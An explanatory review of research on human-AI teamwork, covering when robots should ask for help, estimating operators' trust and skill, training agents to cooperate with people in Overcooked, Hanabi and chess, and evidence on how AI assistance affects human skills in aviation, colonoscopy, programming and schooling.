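expected result with advice − expected result without it > cost of asking

Suppose a robot must choose between two tunnels, one of which is worth 10 points, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the left tunnel is the right choice. If it goes left without asking for advice, it can expect 6 points. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would raise this to 9, so asking is worth up to 3 points. An adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the robot would still go left whatever they said.

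Asmar and Kochenderfer gave their robot an "ask" action. In Tag, a robot that asks must stand still for a turn while the target moves. With a good adviser (λ = 5), the robot that learned reliability asked about three times per chase and scored −7.4, compared with −10.8 for a robot that never asked. With the poor adviser (λ = 1), the learning robot scored −11.0, so asking didn't help, although suggestions of the same quality had helped a good deal when they didn't take up a turn. With a random adviser, it soon asked only rarely, averaging one request every three chases. A robot that treated the random adviser as a good one asked nearly 22 times per chase and scored −15.0.

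A machine can also ask for advice too rarely. In *RockSample*, a simulation of a rover collecting rocks, each request for advice lowered the score by one point. The robots that could learn an adviser's reliability never asked, even when the adviser was almost perfect, because their initial beliefs implied that advice wouldn't be worth the penalty. They therefore never learned how good the adviser was. With the best adviser, a robot that assumed its adviser was good scored 11.8, while a robot that received no advice scored 10.2.

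People watching a robot may also interrupt it without being asked, which affects when it should ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that collects objects from supermarket shelves. It succeeds 97 per cent of the time when its path is clear and 75 per cent when there is an obstacle. Before each object, it either tries alone or asks its supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. The team scores 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, −4 if it fails, 1 if it asks for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupts an attempt.

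The researchers used data from 33 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. When there was an obstacle in the way, supervisors let the robot try 94 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 43 per cent if it was low. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 1.25 points on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4). Trying is therefore worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth 1.

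Trying and asking are equally good when there is about a 73 per cent chance that the supervisor's trust is high. The full POMDP, which also accounts for how each action affects later trust, gives almost exactly the same threshold, so planning for future trust seems to have made little difference to when the robot asked. The best policy was never to ask about easy objects, and to ask about hard ones only when the chance of high trust was below the threshold.

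Mangalindan and colleagues tested this policy on new participants, each of whom also worked with a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. Among the 18 people whose data they used, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other robot, and people reported trusting the trust-aware robot more. Some of the gain was probably luck, because each session had 20 easy and 20 hard objects, and at the robot's stated success rates even a session without interruptions would average only about 81 points.

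The trust-aware robot asks because a distrustful supervisor would probably interrupt anyway, and a request scores higher than an interruption. If the two scored the same, the robot would have no immediate reason to ask. Its chance of success with a hard object is 75 per cent whatever the supervisor thinks, so distrust does not make it more likely to fail.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several operators are available, a machine can use estimates of their abilities to choose between them. The radar system that Kaza and colleagues tested used one set of accuracy figures for all operators. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) estimate each operator's abilities separately. Their nursing robot collects medicines and sometimes gets stuck, for instance when an object is hidden or too big to grasp. It can then call on a local operator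 in the same room or a remote one at a screen.

The system rates each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness on scales from 0 to 1. For each ability it keeps a lower and an upper bound, which start at 0 and 1 and move as results come in. A problem that demands less than the lower bound gets a capability score of 1, one that demands more than the upper bound gets 0, and the score falls steadily in between. With bounds of 0.3 and 0.7, a problem that demands 0.6 gets 0.25. The system averages the three scores and sends the problem to the operator with the highest

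expected reward = average capability score × (urgency and speed term − share of past repair time)

Suppose an urgent problem arises when the local operator has done 60 per cent of the repair work. The local operator has a capability score of 1 and a speed term of 0.85, while the remote operator has 0.8 and 0.65. The local operator gets the job because their expected reward is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the remote operator. If the local operator had done 70 per cent of the work, their expected reward would be 0.15 and the remote operator's would be 0.28. The job would then go to the remote operator, who is less capable but less busy.

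Twenty people tested the system in pairs, solving Sudoku puzzles between calls for help. After the system had spent 20 minutes learning their abilities, teams fixed 85 per cent of problems within the time limit, compared with 69 per cent when the robot chose an operator at random. The robot spent less time stuck, and people solved as many puzzles as before. Remote operators improved from 40.5 to 55 per cent, while local ones were close to 100 per cent either way.

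Random choice is a weak comparison because it assigns a remote operator problems with objects that only someone in the room can pick up. A fixed rule that sent all such problems to the local operator would have avoided this without learning anything about either person. The experiment shows that the choice of operator matters, but it doesn't show how much the estimates of each individual added.

### How the estimates go wrong

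An operator who rejects a machine's advice may distrust the machine, or may be skilled enough to know the answer already. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, in *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, therefore propose treating trust and skill as two separate hidden quantities. They use the game Mastermind, in which a player works out a secret code of four colours while a robot suggests guesses. The robot would estimate both quantities from whether the player accepts each suggestion and how the player's choice turns out.

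The results of a player's own guesses help show whether the player rejects suggestions out of distrust or skill. Suppose a player is equally likely to be a distrustful novice or a capable expert, and either would reject 70 per cent of suggestions. The odds stay even however many suggestions the player rejects. But if the expert's own guesses are good 80 per cent of the time and the novice's 40 per cent, three good guesses in a row raise the chance that the player is an expert to 89 per cent. In many jobs, the result comes too late to be used this way, or never comes. Natarajan and colleagues had collected preliminary data from 36 people but had not yet tested a robot that used the method.

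Body language may also help a machine estimate trust. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a program trained to predict from people's body language how they prefer a robot to move near them, for example how fast and how close. A robot could then learn these preferences without having to ask, but the researchers still have to test the program on a broader range of tasks. Body language can also be misread, since someone who leans away from a robot arm may be reaching for a tool.

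Estimates based on few people can change a great deal in a larger study. *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2023) reports an earlier version of the supermarket experiment with nine participants. In its model, a request for help with a hard object had a 44 per cent chance of turning low trust into high. In the larger study the figure was 13 per cent, with a standard error of 17 points, so the true effect could be zero. A failure with a hard object always turned high trust into low in the first model, but did so only a third of the time in the second. The robot's success rate and the scoring had also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

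A robot has even less information about a partner it has just met, so it must start from an average of other people. The supermarket and table-clearing robots both used one model of behaviour for everyone. Such a model may fit most people but not the disbelievers and oscillators that Guo and Yang described. If a robot wrongly assumes that its partner is skilled, using the partner's advice can be worse than having no advice. In one version of RockSample, a robot that treated a poor adviser (λ = 1) as a good one (λ = 5) scored 15.0, while a robot without advice scored 21.6.

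Skill also changes as people learn or get tired. Asmar and Kochenderfer allowed for this by giving the adviser a 5 per cent chance of changing quality at every step. When the adviser got worse, a robot using this model detected the change sooner than one that assumed constant quality. But without new suggestions, it went back to treating all types of adviser as almost equally likely within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one chase. The model also has the adviser jump at random from one level to another, whereas real fatigue builds up gradually.

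By contrast, a system that doesn't allow for change can overrate an operator whose performance has dropped. Genua and colleagues estimate each operator's abilities from their overall success rate on similar problems, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out fatigue. If an operator solves 45 of 50 such problems, then tires and fails the next five, their success rate is still 82 per cent, and the robot may well call on them again.

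## Training machines to work with unfamiliar or weaker partners

A machine can also become a better partner through practice, without anyone specifying in advance which human abilities it should estimate. In *reinforcement learning*, a program, or *agent*, tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. This can take millions of games, many more than people will play with it, so developers usually have the agent practise with copies of itself. This *self-play* has produced agents that beat human experts at games like Go and StarCraft.

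Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, works less well when the agent has to cooperate with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In their example of a competitive game, the agent chooses a move that will earn 3 points if its opponent replies well and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner replies well but only 1, the worst possible result, if the partner blunders. A partner's mistakes therefore hurt the agent, especially if it has only practised with partners who never make them.

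Self-play also leads to private conventions. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. An agent that practises only with itself settles on one side and never meets a partner who prefers the other. If a task involves five such choices, and each is equally likely to go either way, two agents trained separately will agree on all five only one time in 32.

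### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

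Self-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the human-like partner was slower and made mistakes. But an agent that had practised with that same partner scored far higher, so the partner's weakness can't explain the whole drop.

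The agents' behaviour suggests what went wrong. In one kitchen, a self-trained agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-trained agents usually moved in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tried to remedy this by replacing the agent's copy with a model of a person. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them in half. They used one half to train a model to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*, and the agent practised with this model. They used the other half to build a separate human-like partner for testing. In most kitchens the agent began with self-play and moved gradually to the human model, because agents that started with a competent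 partner often let it do all the work.

The resulting agents did much better with the human-like test partner. With 60 real people, they beat self-trained agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-trained agents' habits, which the test partner could not do. The researchers had left out games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they included these games, the advantage over self-trained agents fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

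The human model may also have helped because it behaved less predictably than a self-trained partner, so the agent saw a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main reason, but they acknowledged that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance without any human data.

### Practising with half-trained partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested that possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), using a method they called *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own conventions, and kept three versions of each: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions, which varied in habits and skill. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent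 had to adapt to them.

The weaker partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game in simulation, with and without them in the practice group.

| Test partner | Practised with all versions | Practised only with fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-trained agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

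The result in the bottom row is unsurprising, since the agent in the middle column had practised with other untrained partners. But it had never practised with a model of human play, and practising with weaker partners more than doubled its score with that model. Half-trained agents presumably resemble people in some ways that make them useful practice partners, such as standing still when they could be moving.

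The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with self-trained agents or agents trained on a human model, and people preferred it to both. It used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The preference over the agent trained on a human model was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). The human model had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so this approach might do better with more data.

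Later work tried to make the practice partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a set of deliberately different conventions. In Coordination Ring, people scored higher with this agent than they averaged with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045), a result no other tested agent achieved.

Each of these agents had practised in the same kitchen where it later worked with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. A program generated new kitchens by moving the pots, onions and delivery points. The researchers trained six partners across these kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and had a new agent practise with them all. The new agent also had to predict the game's next state, which is hard without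 anticipating the partner's next move.

Agents trained in a single kitchen failed when tested in 100 kitchens where no agent had practised. The new agent also scored higher than the other agents when paired with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, although it had never practised there and most of the others had. People rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

This agent seems to have learned to judge its partner's skill, although nobody explicitly programmed it to. A simple classifier using the agent's internal activity could tell better than chance whether a partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, the players it placed in the late stage reported the most experience of Overcooked, though the classifications matched experience only loosely. In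 one situation, the agent dropped its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, which was more efficient if the partner did their share. If the partner was poorly trained, the agent walked to another pot and completed a soup itself.

Zhang and colleagues note that performance still depends on how varied the practice partners and kitchens are. Their new kitchens rearranged familiar objects and kept the same rules, a much smaller change than a household robot would face in a new home. Larger teams may also need different methods. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested its agents in teams of two and three, and people generally rated them above other trained agents. In teams of three, however, human teammates were still hard to match.

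### Cards that only the partner can see

Both cooks in these versions of Overcooked can see the whole kitchen. In the card game *Hanabi*, players see their partners' cards but not their own, so the game tests cooperation under partial observability. Two players hold five cards each and try to build five piles together, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The best score is 25, and the game ends early if the players make three wrong plays.

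Because hints are scarce in Hanabi, good players read more into them than their literal meaning. If one player points out a single red card, the other may infer that it is safe to play. Self-trained agents invent their own codes. Some learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person would be unlikely to guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents trained separately scored just above zero when paired.

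Siu, Peña and colleagues collected published scores for many agents in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). Three of them show how much the partner matters:

| Agent | With itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

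The extra task, predicting which cards were playable, nearly solved the problem of unfamiliar AI partners, but the agent still lost about 15 points when it played with people. An agent can therefore cooperate well with unfamiliar machines and still be a poor partner for a person. These scores come from separate experiments under different conditions, so small differences between them mean little. For comparison, pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

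### When people dislike a partner that scores well

Other-Play's designers trained it to avoid conventions that depend on arbitrary choices, such as which colour means "play". Siu and colleagues compared it with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules based on common human conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, without being told which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better.

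Most of the difference came from experienced players, who rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One had scored 70 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Another player complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Experts expect a hint to have a certain effect, so an agent that ignores the hint may seem incompetent even when the team does well.

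The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference in scores, so Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. People rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally as teammates, perhaps because fewer of them were experienced players. The highest-rated agents included those trained by *off-belief learning*, which starts from what the game itself reveals rather than from private conventions. People can therefore like a trained agent as much as, or more than, one that follows human rules.

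The team's score still only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. With an agent that moved at random excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable, and of the presses made after an agent played a card, 43 per cent came when the card was already known to be unplayable. The researchers suggest that agents should avoid moves that merely look irrational, or explain them beforehand. Avoiding them could lower the team's score, however, if an odd-looking move is the best one.

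People's preferences matter more at work than in an experiment, because at work they may be able to switch off a partner they dislike, even if it improves their results.

### Testing agents without recruiting people

Experiments with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from a large collection of human games. Other researchers can submit agents to play with these stand-ins in teams of two or three. The organisers released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little data. They keep the stand-ins on their own system because a team that could download them could train an agent to suit those particular partners, and a high score would no longer be good evidence of how well the agent plays with unfamiliar ones.

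The challenge makes scores easier to compare, but testing with stand-ins for human players can't measure whether people would want to play with the agent again. The stand-ins may also fail to adapt as people do, and in Overcooked, people's adaptation narrowed the differences between agents.

Which partner is best for a person may depend on that person's skill. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents did better than human experts when paired with a range of strangers. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, did clearly better than the agents when paired with other experts. The agents tended to do better with everyone else, though each group played only a few games. An average over all partners would not show this difference.

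### A strong chess engine with a weak partner

Chess makes the problem of unequal skill especially clear because engines now play far better than any person. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used collaborative forms of chess in which a strong engine shares a game with a much weaker one. Ordinary engines, which look for the best move as if they will also choose the moves that follow, proved to be inadequate partners.

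Suppose a stronger engine and a weaker partner take turns moving the same pieces. A sharp attack wins 90 per cent of games if the partner finds the right follow-up, but 20 per cent if not. A quieter move wins 70 per cent with the right follow-up and 60 per cent without it. If the partner finds it 95 per cent of the time, the attack wins about 87 per cent of games and the quiet move about 70. If the partner finds it 40 per cent of the time, the attack wins 48 per cent and the quiet move 64. The engine should choose the quiet move whenever its partner would find the follow-up less than two-thirds of the time.

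The researchers developed three ways to make a chess engine allow for a weaker partner's mistakes and style. In two collaborative forms of chess, their engines outperformed a leading engine based on AlphaZero, a program that learned by self-play. They did so despite being weaker at ordinary chess, so the best player is not always the best partner. Because the weaker partners were also engines, the result is less certain for people, who may change how they play once they notice what their partner is doing.

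### What games leave out

Mistakes in these experiments had minor consequences. Players in the fictitious co-play study earned ten cents per soup, and collisions between the simulated cooks injured nobody. An agent trained for a high average score may occasionally fail disastrously if its gains the rest of the time are large enough to compensate. Such failures would be unacceptable in a robot that works beside people.

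Fictitious co-play also needs a known and fixed reward. Games provide one, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, in a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves. An agent whose practice partners all made onion soup spoils this person's plan. To fix that, the agent would need practice partners with different preferences, including some that lower the official score. More variety in skill would not be enough, because even the weakest partners were learning to earn the same reward.

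Most of these experiments last no more than an hour or two, so they provide little evidence of how a person's skill changes over months. People did improve within a session of Hanabi, but in fictitious co-play the agent trains with partners that never change, so a half-trained cook stays half-trained whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore raise the score by taking over every job a beginner finds difficult, with no penalty for the practice the beginner loses.

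## What automation does to people's own skills

When a machine takes over part of a job, the operator no longer practices that part. Any loss of skill matters most when the machine is unavailable or wrong. Researchers have reported results ranging from a clear loss of skill to a lasting gain, partly because they have studied four different effects.

*Deskilling* occurs when a person loses a skill because a machine now does the work. A beginner who uses the machine from the start may never fully acquire the skill. Some people keep the skill but make less effort when they have to work alone. People can also learn from a machine and then do better without it than if they had never used it.

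These effects are easy to confuse if researchers test people only once, after taking the machine away. A score of 64 per cent is a decline for someone who used to score 75, but an improvement for someone who started at 50. A better experiment would test everyone unaided first, choose some people at random to work with the machine while the rest do the same work without it, and then retest everyone unaided. The table gives invented scores for each effect.

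| | Both groups before | Machine group after | Other group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | 75% | 64% | 75% |
| Never fully acquiring it | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Making less effort | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Learning from the machine | 50% | 75% | 70% |

Test scores can fall because people have lost a skill or because they are making less effort, so the researchers would also need a test that pays for correct answers. Payment should close the gap if people were making less effort, but not if they had lost the skill. Another test some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. The experiment might have to run for months or years, because an established skill may fade slowly.

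How people use the machine also matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that in many experiments, researchers randomly assign who gets an AI assistant but let people choose what to ask it. If those who ask for explanations learn more than those who ask for answers, this may be because keener learners ask for explanations. To find out, researchers would also have to randomly assign how people use the assistant.

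### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Casner and colleagues (2014) graded 16 airline pilots as they flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation, and asked them what they were thinking about. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised, whereas Bainbridge had expected operators' fine manual control to fade without use. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

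*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation research the best-established template for how automation affects skill. If the template is right, testing how smoothly a pilot flies by hand would miss the skills most at risk.

But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they couldn't tell whether the pilots had lost the mental skills or had never been much better at them. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This may be because active supervision maintains those skills, or because pilots with a weaker grasp of the flight find it harder to stay interested.

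### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, to find and remove growths called polyps. The most important polyps to find are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

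Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

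Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

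| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found a statistically significant rise only among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last, so there was no sign of deskilling or lasting learning.

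The Polish study's detection rate covered adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study's covered all types of polyp that the doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres. AI seems to help a good deal with small growths. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5 to 33.7 per cent. If doctors who get used to AI mainly become worse at spotting tiny adenomas, the decline would appear in the Polish rate but mostly not in the Norwegian one. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced as before (0.063 and 0.062), though these were rare enough that chance could hide a change.

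The timing differed too. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations between days with AI, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after they no longer had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the AI, since it hadn't improved their results.

Neither study assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so other changes may have affected the results. In Poland, the later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the centres introduced AI. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. The doctors also seem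 to have been busier after the introduction, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas regardless of AI. The study covers 795 examinations before the introduction and 1,382 after it (648 without AI and 734 with it), even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre.

Margondai and colleagues report other published criticisms, including that the study gave no figures for how long doctors spent looking. Critics also noted that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which seems inconsistent with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and so did the detection rate. The average varies more from patient to patient, so its result is less certain.

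In Norway, the apparent rise in the detection rate among inexperienced doctors, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, comes almost entirely from a change in how the examinations were divided among them. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8 per cent. Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors found polyps less often.

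The absence of a significant change also doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends from about 23 per cent, a fall, to about 31 per cent, a rise, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors gained experience throughout the study, whose last phase came on average 17 months after the first. They might have improved more without AI, but there was no comparison group of trainees who worked without it.

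In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall in the three years after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* took this as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that over such a long period, ordinary experience may have masked an effect of the AI.

The Polish doctors had already acquired the skill, and three months is a short time to lose what they had practised for decades. A change in attention or effort seems more likely than a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may also search less widely on days without it. If so, the decline could reverse quickly, but it would still harm patients as long as doctors alternated between days with and without AI.

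### Beginners who let an assistant do the work

Experiments with learners can assign people at random, which makes their results easier to interpret. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio as quickly as possible. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

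According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The typical person without AI did better than about three-quarters of those with it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an assistant writes. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions for the AI.

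These programmers had no Trio skills to lose, because Trio was new to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can finish a job with AI but learn less from doing it. The size of the difference is less certain, because each group had 26 people. Six people in the group without AI had scored full marks on a preliminary quiz about related programming, compared with three in the AI group, so the group without AI may have started slightly ahead.

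Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People who had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, while those who delegated everything averaged 39 per cent. The lowest scorers, at 24 per cent, repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their mistakes, and were also the slowest. The patterns average only about four people each, and participants chose their own way of working, so the figures can't show that copying the best pattern would help.

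Bastani and colleagues (2025) found similar harm in school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* describes their experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those who had only their books and notes, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

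An AI assistant can improve people's work without doing much to improve their own skills. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants without technical training, who did data science tasks better with AI but lost that advantage when they lost access. Those researchers compared the assistant to an exoskeleton. In a separate experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved participants' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

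### Giving up sooner

People may do worse without an assistant because they have stopped trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fraction problems in the first two experiments and reading questions in the third. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had each solution, so they could type "answer?" and get it at once. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip problems, and neither skipping nor answering wrongly was penalized.

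| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems, which removed 26 per cent of the people without AI but only 3 per cent of those with it, because weak participants could reach three with the assistant's help. In the second experiment they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

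Skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in any of the three experiments. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI had a skip rate 7 points higher and a solve rate 13 points lower. Even if they would have solved every extra question they skipped, a gap of 6 points would remain. Some of that may come from people trying less hard without skipping, and some from missed practice, since the people without AI had just done the earlier problems themselves. Participants had little reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. A bonus for each correct answer would have helped separate effort from skill.

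In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They went on to solve 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. The two groups may have differed to begin with, so asking for answers may not have caused the gap. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent for the group that never had one. Both had worked without help, so the people who ignored the assistant must have differed in some other way, such as in ability or motivation.

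Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave their 124 participants more reason to try by paying a bonus for each logic puzzle they solved. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, two groups could pay a small part of the bonus to see where one object belonged. The price was nearly twice as high for one of these groups as for the other, and a third group could not get help.

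All three groups improved from the first phase to the last, both unaided. The gain in correctly placed objects per minute was 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. In the last phase, participants who had received cheap help placed objects as accurately as the others but took longer. This looks like slower learning rather than lost skill, because nobody had a skill to lose at the start and even the cheap-help group improved a good deal. However, if cheap help had no effect on learning, chance would still produce a difference this large between cheap help and no AI, in the expected direction, nearly one time in ten.

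Improvement was more clearly related to how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent more of the time thinking for themselves improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. People chose how long to wait, so this too is only an association. Judging participants by their speed with AI overestimated how well they would do alone, and an employer who judges trainees by their assisted work could make the same mistake.

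### People who learn from the machine

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of what most of these experiments found. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), they gave some of 211 students access to an AI assistant during a learning session and then tested everyone without it. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, both groups had forgotten some of the material, but part of the advantage remained. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the early gain.

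As in the other experiments, the benefit went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. The results may differ between experiments partly because the tasks encouraged different kinds of use. Programmers told to finish fast have good reason to let an assistant write the whole solution if it can, while a student preparing for a test has more to gain from an explanation.

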